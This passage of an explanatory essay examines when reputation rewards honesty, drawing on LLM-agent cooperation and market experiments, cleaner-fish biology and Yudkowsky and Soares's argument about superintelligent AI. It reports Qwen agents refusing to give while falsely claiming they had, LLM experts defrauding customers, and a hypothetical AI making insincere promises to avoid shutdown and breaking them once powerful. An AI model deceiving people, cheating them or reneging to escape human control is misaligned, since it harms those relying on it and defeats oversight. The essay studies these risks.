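When donors could lie about themselves, cooperation survived in five of the eight models and fell to 22% or less in the other three. The paper concludes that it generally survives. Qwen agents never gave, and only 36% of their reports on themselves were true. One explained in its notes that it would refuse to give and claim to have given, because conflicting reports might leave later donors unsure. All the Qwen agents reasoned in much the same way, so none earned anything.

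Open cheats did badly. When one agent always refused to give and said nothing, the others gave it less and less as complaints built up. In another test, two agents always refused to give, praised each other and accused honest agents of cheating. With most models, the honest agents still earned more on average. Both tests used crude cheats, whereas the dangerous ones in Vanderschraaf's simulations dealt honestly with most partners and lied about their victims.

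Some of the cooperation in the main results also depended on a hint in the prompts, which explained how to check whether a one-time change of plan would benefit the agent. Without this hint, cooperation fell from 94% to 58% for LLaMA and from 73% to 46% for Kimi, but rose from 60% to 91% for Gemini. Each figure is an average of only five runs, which often differed widely, so chance may explain part of these changes. When agents could no longer keep notes on their own reasoning, Kimi and Qwen stopped giving, while DeepSeek's reasoning model and o4-mini were hardly affected.

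### Markets run by language models

Zhu and colleagues then tested a market with six sellers and six buyers. A seller could supply high quality, which cost 1 to produce, or low quality, which cost nothing. Buyers could order a customised product for 3, order a standard one for 1, or buy nothing. A high-quality seller earned 2 on a customised order and nothing on a standard one, while a low-quality seller earned 3 on a customised order and 1 on a standard one. A customised product was worth buying only from a seller who delivered high quality. Buyers posted public reviews afterwards. The prompts matched buyers with sellers, so a buyer could avoid a bad seller only by refusing the deal, although the paper describes buyers as selecting sellers.

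| | High quality | Customised orders | Seller's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, no reviews | 11% | 8% | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, reviews | 99% | 95% | 1.91 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct, no reviews | 26% | 15% | 1.05 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct, reviews | 99% | 38% | 0.76 |

Reviews made both DeepSeek's and Kimi's sellers almost perfectly honest, but only DeepSeek's sellers gained from it. A good reputation rewards honesty only if buyers act on it, and Kimi's buyers kept ordering mostly standard products, so its sellers paid for quality without getting better orders in return. Across the eight models, sellers earned more with reviews in four cases and less in the other four.

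Reviews may do less to keep sellers honest when customers can't judge what they bought, as with a car repair that may not have been necessary. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) examined such markets, with language models as both experts and customers. Experts with default or self-interested instructions tried to defraud customers when they could. Over 16 rounds most customers learned to enter the market, but they relied on low prices and ignored the experts' incentives to cheat. Reputation had ambiguous effects on honesty, and its benefits were less stable than in experiments with people. Instructing the experts to care about something besides their own profit did change their honesty.

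### Records without commentary

In a broader comparison, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found reputation to be the weakest of several remedies. *CoopEval* had six models play four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. In the reputation condition, agents played with changing partners and saw records from the last three rounds. The table shows what share of the possible gain from full cooperation the agents achieved.

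| Arrangement | Share of the gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, partner's past meetings | 32% |
| Reputation, also earlier partners' meetings | 23% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 70% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% |

Agents need the longer history to recognise a justified refusal, but they cooperated less when they had it. They also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history, which is the opposite of what indirect reciprocity requires. They did punish defection: when a partner had just defected, they refused to cooperate 80% to 100% of the time.

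Several differences could explain why Zhu and colleagues found so much more cooperation than Tewolde and colleagues did in *CoopEval*. In Zhu's donation game, help was worth five times what the donor gave up, compared with twice in the *CoopEval* prisoner's dilemma. Zhu's agents all ran on the same model, and their prompts contained hints. They also read judgements in ordinary language, whereas the *CoopEval* agents saw only lists of moves. The trials with 1s and 0s suggest that this last difference matters, at least for some models.

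### Learning from reward alone

Language models start these games with ideas about reputation learned from human writing, so programs that learn only from their own rewards are a better test of whether agents can discover cooperation by themselves.

*The Reciprocity Gradient* explains why this is difficult. If a learner helps someone, the recipient's rating of the learner changes how a third agent later treats it, which in turn affects the third agent's own rating, and so on. Standard learning methods try to link each act to rewards that arrive much later through this chain. In the study's harder tests, these methods failed and learned to treat everyone the same, for example by giving almost nothing.

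In the paper's own method, the learner models each other agent from what it observes, then calculates how a small change in its own behavior would affect the others' opinions and, through them, its reward. When it could meet the same agents again, the learner reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. It learned whom to help and how to rate others without being told what a high rating meant. When each pair met only once, it reached 79%, and its ratings no longer depended on what the other agent had done.

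However, the other agents followed fixed strategies. The method therefore shows that a learner can fit into a community that already responds to reputation, but not that a group of learners could create one. In 2021 experiments by Nicolas Anastassacos and colleagues, which the paper cites, cooperation emerged only when the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or gave learners an extra internal reward. In a prisoner's dilemma against two agents that used stern judging, the learner also found a weak point in that norm and learned that it could profit by exploiting partners in good standing.

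Geng and colleagues also supply the norm. When everyone's reputation is known and γ is above c/b, learners that start out refusing everyone can learn the cooperative strategy for each of the leading eight rules. The study doesn't test whether learners would discover the rules themselves.

Geng and colleagues also show that cooperation among learners doesn't always mean that cooperating pays more. In a single-round donation game, where giving costs the donor c and brings the recipient b, optimistic learners may keep giving most of the time if their rate of random moves is below 1 − √(c/b), which is 42% when b = 3 and c = 1. They refuse too rarely to find out that refusing pays more. If they explore more, the cooperation disappears.

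### Borrowed norms and selection

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may rely on human assumptions about praise, blame and punishment. Consistent with this, o4-mini's giving fell from 98% to 20% when it had to interpret unexplained 1s and 0s. The results would still be relevant, because commercial agents will probably also learn from human text. But the agents would be using a norm that people developed, and further training for profit could weaken it.

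The payoffs in most of these games are only numbers in a prompt. An agent told to maximise points may behave differently when its owner's money is at stake, or when it recognises a textbook dilemma as a test. Agents in the experiments by Vallinder and Hughes, Ren and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues kept the same names throughout a game, whereas an owner on the ERC-8004 registry can register any number of new agents.

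Selection can change agents' behaviour in ways that their instructions don't reveal. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 solve arithmetic problems for pay. New agents with altered copies of successful agents' prompts replaced bankrupt ones, and no agent knew how the market worked. When wrong answers lost money, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. When agents instead paid for every piece of text they wrote and lost nothing for wrong answers, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Working carefully took more text, so selection for agents that spent less also removed careful ones.

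Honesty could disappear in the same way if it takes effort. A phone seller that tests every battery before describing it has higher expenses than one that guesses, and customers who look only at price will favour the seller that guesses.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which survival was random. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, perhaps by chance or because the model tends to write more careful prompts when asked to vary an existing one. Vallinder and Hughes did not run a comparison like this.

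Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection by letting models that earned more become more common. With repeated games, the share of the possible gain that agents achieved rose from 59% to 99%. With no arrangement to support cooperation, GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most games, but it earned less than any other model and selection eliminated it. They did not run this test for reputation, because an agent's payoff there depends on the whole mix of partners it meets. In Zhu and colleagues' main results, all the agents in a game ran on the same model. These results therefore can't show whether GPT-4o Mini, which gives even when giving can't raise its payoff, would earn as much as DeepSeek's reasoning model, which doesn't, if they played together.

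## Scruples that reputation does not reward

In the condition p × a × L > g, L is the future value a cheat loses once others know what he did. L can be zero even if everybody knows, because his victims may have nowhere else to go, his audience may not object, or he may have grown so powerful that he no longer needs anyone's good opinion. An agent that refuses to cheat in these situations gives up g and gets nothing in return.

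### Victims with nowhere else to go

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith suggested that agents in fierce competition might still have slight reasons to be nice to one another, but added that people aren't nice to the weak. Biologists have studied a similar problem in the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish whose customers differ in how they can respond when it treats them badly.

A cleaner wrasse stays at one spot on the reef, its cleaning station, and eats parasites off other fish, called clients. It may deal with more than 2,000 clients a day. It prefers their mucus to most parasites, so biologists treat a bite of mucus as cheating. They can count the bites because the client jolts when bitten.

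Bshary and Noë, in *The Ubiquitous Influence of Partner Choice* (2003), distinguish resident clients, whose small territories give them access to only one cleaning station, from choosy clients, which roam more widely and can visit several. When one of each wanted service at the same time, cleaners served the choosy client first in 65 of 66 cases, although it was the smaller fish in 21 of them. *The interplay between satiation and temptation*, which reanalyses field records of 16 cleaners, notes that cleaners hardly ever ignore choosy clients. But when cleaners are scarce, choosy clients become more willing to wait and lose their priority.

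To test whether cleaners favour choosy clients only because those clients carry more food, Bshary and Grutter, in *Experimental evidence that partner choice is a driving force* (2002), offered 12 cleaners two plastic plates with equal amounts of prawn. The researchers removed the "choosy" plate if a cleaner started on the "resident" plate, but left the resident plate in place if it started on the choosy one. By the second session of five trials, 10 of the 12 cleaners usually went to the choosy plate first. The researchers then swapped the plates' roles, and after two more sessions 11 of the 12 had switched. Cleaners can therefore learn to serve clients that won't wait first, even when those clients offer no extra food.

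Biting follows a different pattern. The table shows how often clients jolted, which depended on what they could do about a bite.

| Client | What it can do about a bite | Jolts per 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Predator | Eat the cleaner | Almost none |
| Choosy client, alone | Go to another station | About 5 |
| Choosy client in a large school | Little, because it stays with the school | About 20 |
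| Resident | Chase the cleaner | About 5, but typically none on the next visit after a chase |

Hammerstein and Noë write that clients that can't switch get inferior service. Residents, which can't switch, do wait longer, but they jolted no more often than choosy clients of similar size. They make up for their lack of alternatives by chasing cheats, which takes effort but works. Fish in schools can reach other stations, but they would lose the school if they left. The figure for schooling fish comes from unpublished observations of only two species.

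A client that can neither leave nor retaliate does worst. When researchers put an anaesthetised, parasite-free surgeonfish in the tank, most cleaners scraped at its skin instead of eating the prawns provided.

### Behaving well for those who can leave

Clients also watch how cleaners treat other clients. They almost always invited a cleaner to clean them if they had just seen it part peacefully from another client, but only about 15% of the time if they had seen that client dart off or chase the cleaner.

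In *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism* (2006), Bshary and Grutter tested whether cleaners can learn to cheat less when cheating could drive away a watching client. They again used plates, each with two fish flakes and two pieces of prawn, which cleaners prefer. Eating prawn stood for cheating, and the researchers removed the plate as soon as a cleaner ate any. For half the cleaners, they also removed a second plate when the cleaner ate prawn from the first, as if a watching client had left.

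A cleaner in this group could eat three items from the first plate, two flakes and a piece of prawn, but would then lose both plates. If it left the prawn, it could eat three more items from the second plate, for a total of five. The median cleaner left the prawn on the first plate in 7 of 20 trials, compared with 1.5 of 20 when the second plate stayed regardless. The audience made a clear difference, but a typical cleaner still ate the prawn about two thirds of the time. The University of Queensland's *One bite can destroy reputation* (2011) reports that cleaners also cooperated more in front of real fish.

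How much an audience restrains a cleaner seems to depend on who is watching. In unpublished field data that Bshary and Noë cite, cleaners bit less when a larger number of choosy clients were watching, and this held for 15 of 16 client species. When the onlookers were residents, it held for only 9 of 14, which could easily be chance. The difference makes sense because residents have no other cleaner to visit, but Bshary and Noë want more data before relying on it.

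Some cleaner wrasse exploit the clients that watch them. Binning, Rey and colleagues (2017), in *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse*, describe individuals that stroke small resident fish with their fins, which attracts other clients, and then bite the newcomers. Among 47 cleaners on an Egyptian reef, five were frequent biters. In about half of their encounters with small residents, these five only stroked the client. They bit in 70% of the encounters that came right after, compared with an expected 55%. The small residents had little mucus worth stealing, so the cleaners gave up little by treating them well, and a watching client would have been wrong to take the good treatment as evidence that the cleaner was honest.

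People can be as helpless against cheating as the surgeonfish. A care worker looking after a man with dementia could take money from his drawer without his noticing. Even if he noticed, he might be unable to complain or find another carer. An honest carer earns no reputation with him for leaving the money alone. A daughter who checks the drawer and chooses the care company can deter theft, but then the man's safety depends on having such a daughter.

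### Audiences that want something else

Even a well-informed audience with many potential partners to choose from rewards only behaviour it approves of. In *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson explained why an audience could approve of almost any behaviour. They considered a "moralistic" strategy, which punishes both people who break a rule and people who fail to punish rule-breakers.

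Suppose ten traders all follow this strategy. Each trader loses 1 by obeying the rule. Punishing someone takes 0.5 from the punisher and 1 from the target. A trader who breaks the rule saves 1 but loses 9, because the other nine punish her. A trader who doesn't punish her saves 0.5 but loses 8, because the remaining eight punish him. Everyone therefore does best to obey and to punish, whether or not the rule benefits anyone.

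The rule could equally be to deliver honest goods, to wear an uncomfortable hat, or never to tell customers about a known fault. Under the last rule, a scrupulous trader who warns her customers loses 9 each time. She also gets into trouble if she stays silent but won't punish a colleague who speaks up.

The result shows only that a bad rule can last once everyone enforces it. Bad rules may still be less likely to arise than good ones, and a group that wastes its efforts may lose out to a group with a more useful rule. Outsiders can also remove the incentive to obey. If the customers learn which trader warned them and bring her enough business to make up for the 9 she loses, she is no worse off for breaking the rule.

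Audiences also differ in whom they want to protect. Suppose a cloth merchant can gain 500 by cheating a foreign buyer, but would lose future business with foreigners worth 400. Her business with her own town is worth 5,000. If the townspeople would shun her for cheating, she would lose 5,400 in total, so honesty is more profitable. If they don't care how she treats foreigners, she would lose only 400, and honesty would leave her 100 worse off than a rival who cheats.

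Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) pooled many experiments in *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* and found that people cooperated somewhat more with members of their own group, by about a third of a standard deviation. The gap was larger when both sides knew that they belonged to the same group than when only one did, as we would expect if people favour insiders partly to keep a good reputation among them. An agent that treats outsiders as well as insiders may then get no credit for its good conduct toward outsiders.

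### When generosity is held against people

Audiences sometimes react to good conduct with hostility, much as some assessment rules penalise a donor for helping a cheat. Raihani and Power review the evidence in *No good deed goes unpunished* (2021) and suggest that this happens mainly because observers suspect a selfish motive or think the good deed harms them.

People are suspicious of those who advertise their good deeds or profit from them. They think less of charity donors who have a personal connection to the cause, and give less credit to companies whose good works help their profits. This complicates the idea that reputation rewards good conduct, because the more obviously an agent benefits from its honesty, the less that honesty may impress people. Being open about the benefit can help, though. Companies that presented the business case for their good works made a better impression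 than those that presented the moral case, perhaps because they avoided looking hypocritical.

A good deed can harm others by making them look worse. In one experiment, players contributed to a common pool and could vote after each round to expel someone. They expelled the most generous members as often as the worst free-riders. One player explained, "He makes us all look bad." In similar games, some players paid to fine the generous. People who weren't playing rarely did this, which fits that player's explanation, since nobody was comparing them with the generous player. The fines were most common when players were competing to be picked for a later game. So partner choice gives people a reason to be generous but also gives their rivals a reason to punish them for it.

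Raihani and Power also describe research on "do-gooder derogation", in which people disparage others for acting on moral grounds, for example by refusing to eat animal products. This is closer to a scrupulous agent's position than the experiments on gifts are. A plumber who won't pad her bills may be popular with customers but unpopular with colleagues who pad theirs, because her bills show what the work should cost. She may do well if customers choose their own plumber, but she may not if a manager assigns the jobs and listens to her colleagues.

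The review collects cases in which good deeds backfired, so it can't show how often this happens. It also cites field studies from many societies in which generous people received more help. The hostile reactions seem to come mainly from rivals, who are only part of most people's audience.

### Agents that outgrow their partners

An agent may also become so strong that it no longer matters to it what others think of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discuss this case in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine a young AI that doesn't care what humans want but that humans could still shut down. The AI promises that if humans let it grow into a superintelligence, it will spend a significant share of the universe's resources on a future they would consider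 wonderful.

Yudkowsky and Soares think humans should refuse, partly because of how they think honour evolved. A reputation for keeping promises benefits people, but mostly in the distant future, and natural selection cannot easily produce genes that make people keep only the promises that affect their reputation. A general distaste for lying and cheating was easier to evolve, so people sometimes keep promises that bring them nothing, and a few have even chosen death over dishonour. Yudkowsky and Soares see honour as a shortcut that evolution happened to take, and they doubt that gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI systems by making many small adjustments, would take the same one.

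Yudkowsky and Soares add that human honour isn't very reliable either, especially when one side becomes much stronger. European powers broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist. They acknowledge exceptions, including treaties that Europeans mostly kept and rulers who generously rewarded foreign supporters.

Without honour, the AI would need a practical reason to keep its word. While it is weak, it has one because humans can shut it down. Once it is a superintelligence, they can't punish it and have nothing it needs, so L is zero, as it is for a player who knows that this is the last round.

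The AI might want to commit itself in advance, since the deal benefits both sides, but the humans can't tell a sincere promise from a false one. The AI might be lying, or it might be mistaken about what it will want later. It could offer them tools for reading its mind, but they would have no way to know whether the tools worked. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the humans to someone who can't tell a working car from a broken one. Dealers who notice his ignorance will offer him broken cars. If a working car is worth $10,000 to him and a broken one is worth nothing, he should pay $8,000 for a car only if he is more than 80% sure that it works.

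This ignorance also removes the AI's incentive to be sincere. Let f be the share of resources that the AI promises to humans, r the chance that humans release a sincere AI, and s the chance that they release an insincere one. If the AI gets nothing unless they release it, sincerity pays when

**r(1 − f) > s**

If humans can't tell a sincere AI from an insincere one, r equals s and sincerity only loses the AI the share f. Even imperfect judgement could make sincerity the better choice. If the AI promises a tenth of the resources, it does better by being sincere once an insincere AI's chance of release is more than 10% lower than a sincere one's. Humans would need much better judgement than this for their own safety, because they could lose everything through a single mistake.

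The calculation also assumes that the AI can't abandon its sincerity after its release. Humans would therefore have to judge the superintelligence the AI will become, not just its present intentions. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the young AI to a four-year-old, whose promises few people think are binding in adulthood. They accept that two superintelligences might be able to read each other's minds well enough to make an agreement, as FairBot reads another program, but humans could not take part in it.

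Yudkowsky and Soares think people should keep promises to AI systems even if the systems aren't conscious, a scruple that reputation may never reward. In 2024, some users got more thorough answers from ChatGPT by promising it $2,000 that they never intended to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this wrong.

### Why a superintelligence might still keep its word

Other powerful agents might be watching, such as rival AI systems or alien civilisations, and a superintelligence could lose these watchers' trust by betraying humans. This protects humans only if the watchers find out about the betrayal, have something the superintelligence wants, and see the betrayal as a sign of how it would treat them. A reef fish that sees a cleaner bite another client has reason to worry because it could be next, but a powerful watcher may not see itself in the same position as humans. Yudkowsky and Soares think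 the most realistic AI is like a dealer who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else, and a mechanic who understands this has no reason to stay away. Watchers that can read the AI's mind directly don't need its record with humans.

Power might also stay divided, so that no AI can ever ignore everyone else. Humans would need lasting leverage of their own, like the resident fish that can chase a cleaner. They could have this through, for example, control of something that AI systems need, or a place in a legal system that the strongest agents have reasons to uphold. A balance of power among AI systems isn't enough by itself. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two superintelligences could jointly build a third that both trust and gradually hand power over to it. If superintelligences can settle their disputes this way, they may have no reason to include humans.

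The remaining possibility is that training gives an AI a lasting disposition to keep its promises, even when nothing rewards it for doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AI systems may keep deals, especially if they have been trained to talk like honourable people. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o Mini kept giving when it had nothing to gain, but DeepSeek's reasoning model did not.

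For such a disposition to protect humans, training has to produce a commitment to promises as humans understand them, not to something that resembled promise-keeping in the training examples. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the two to diverge as the AI becomes more capable, much as a taste for sugar and fat that once kept people alive now leads them to ice cream. The commitment also has to survive later training and any changes the AI makes to itself. An AI that valued keeping its word would have a reason to protect that value when modifying itself, but this helps only if training produced the right value.

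Such an AI would still give up the share it had promised, while a rival that had promised nothing, or had broken its promise, would keep everything. A lasting disposition therefore protects humans only if the AI that has it can give up that share and still stay ahead of AI systems that lack the disposition.
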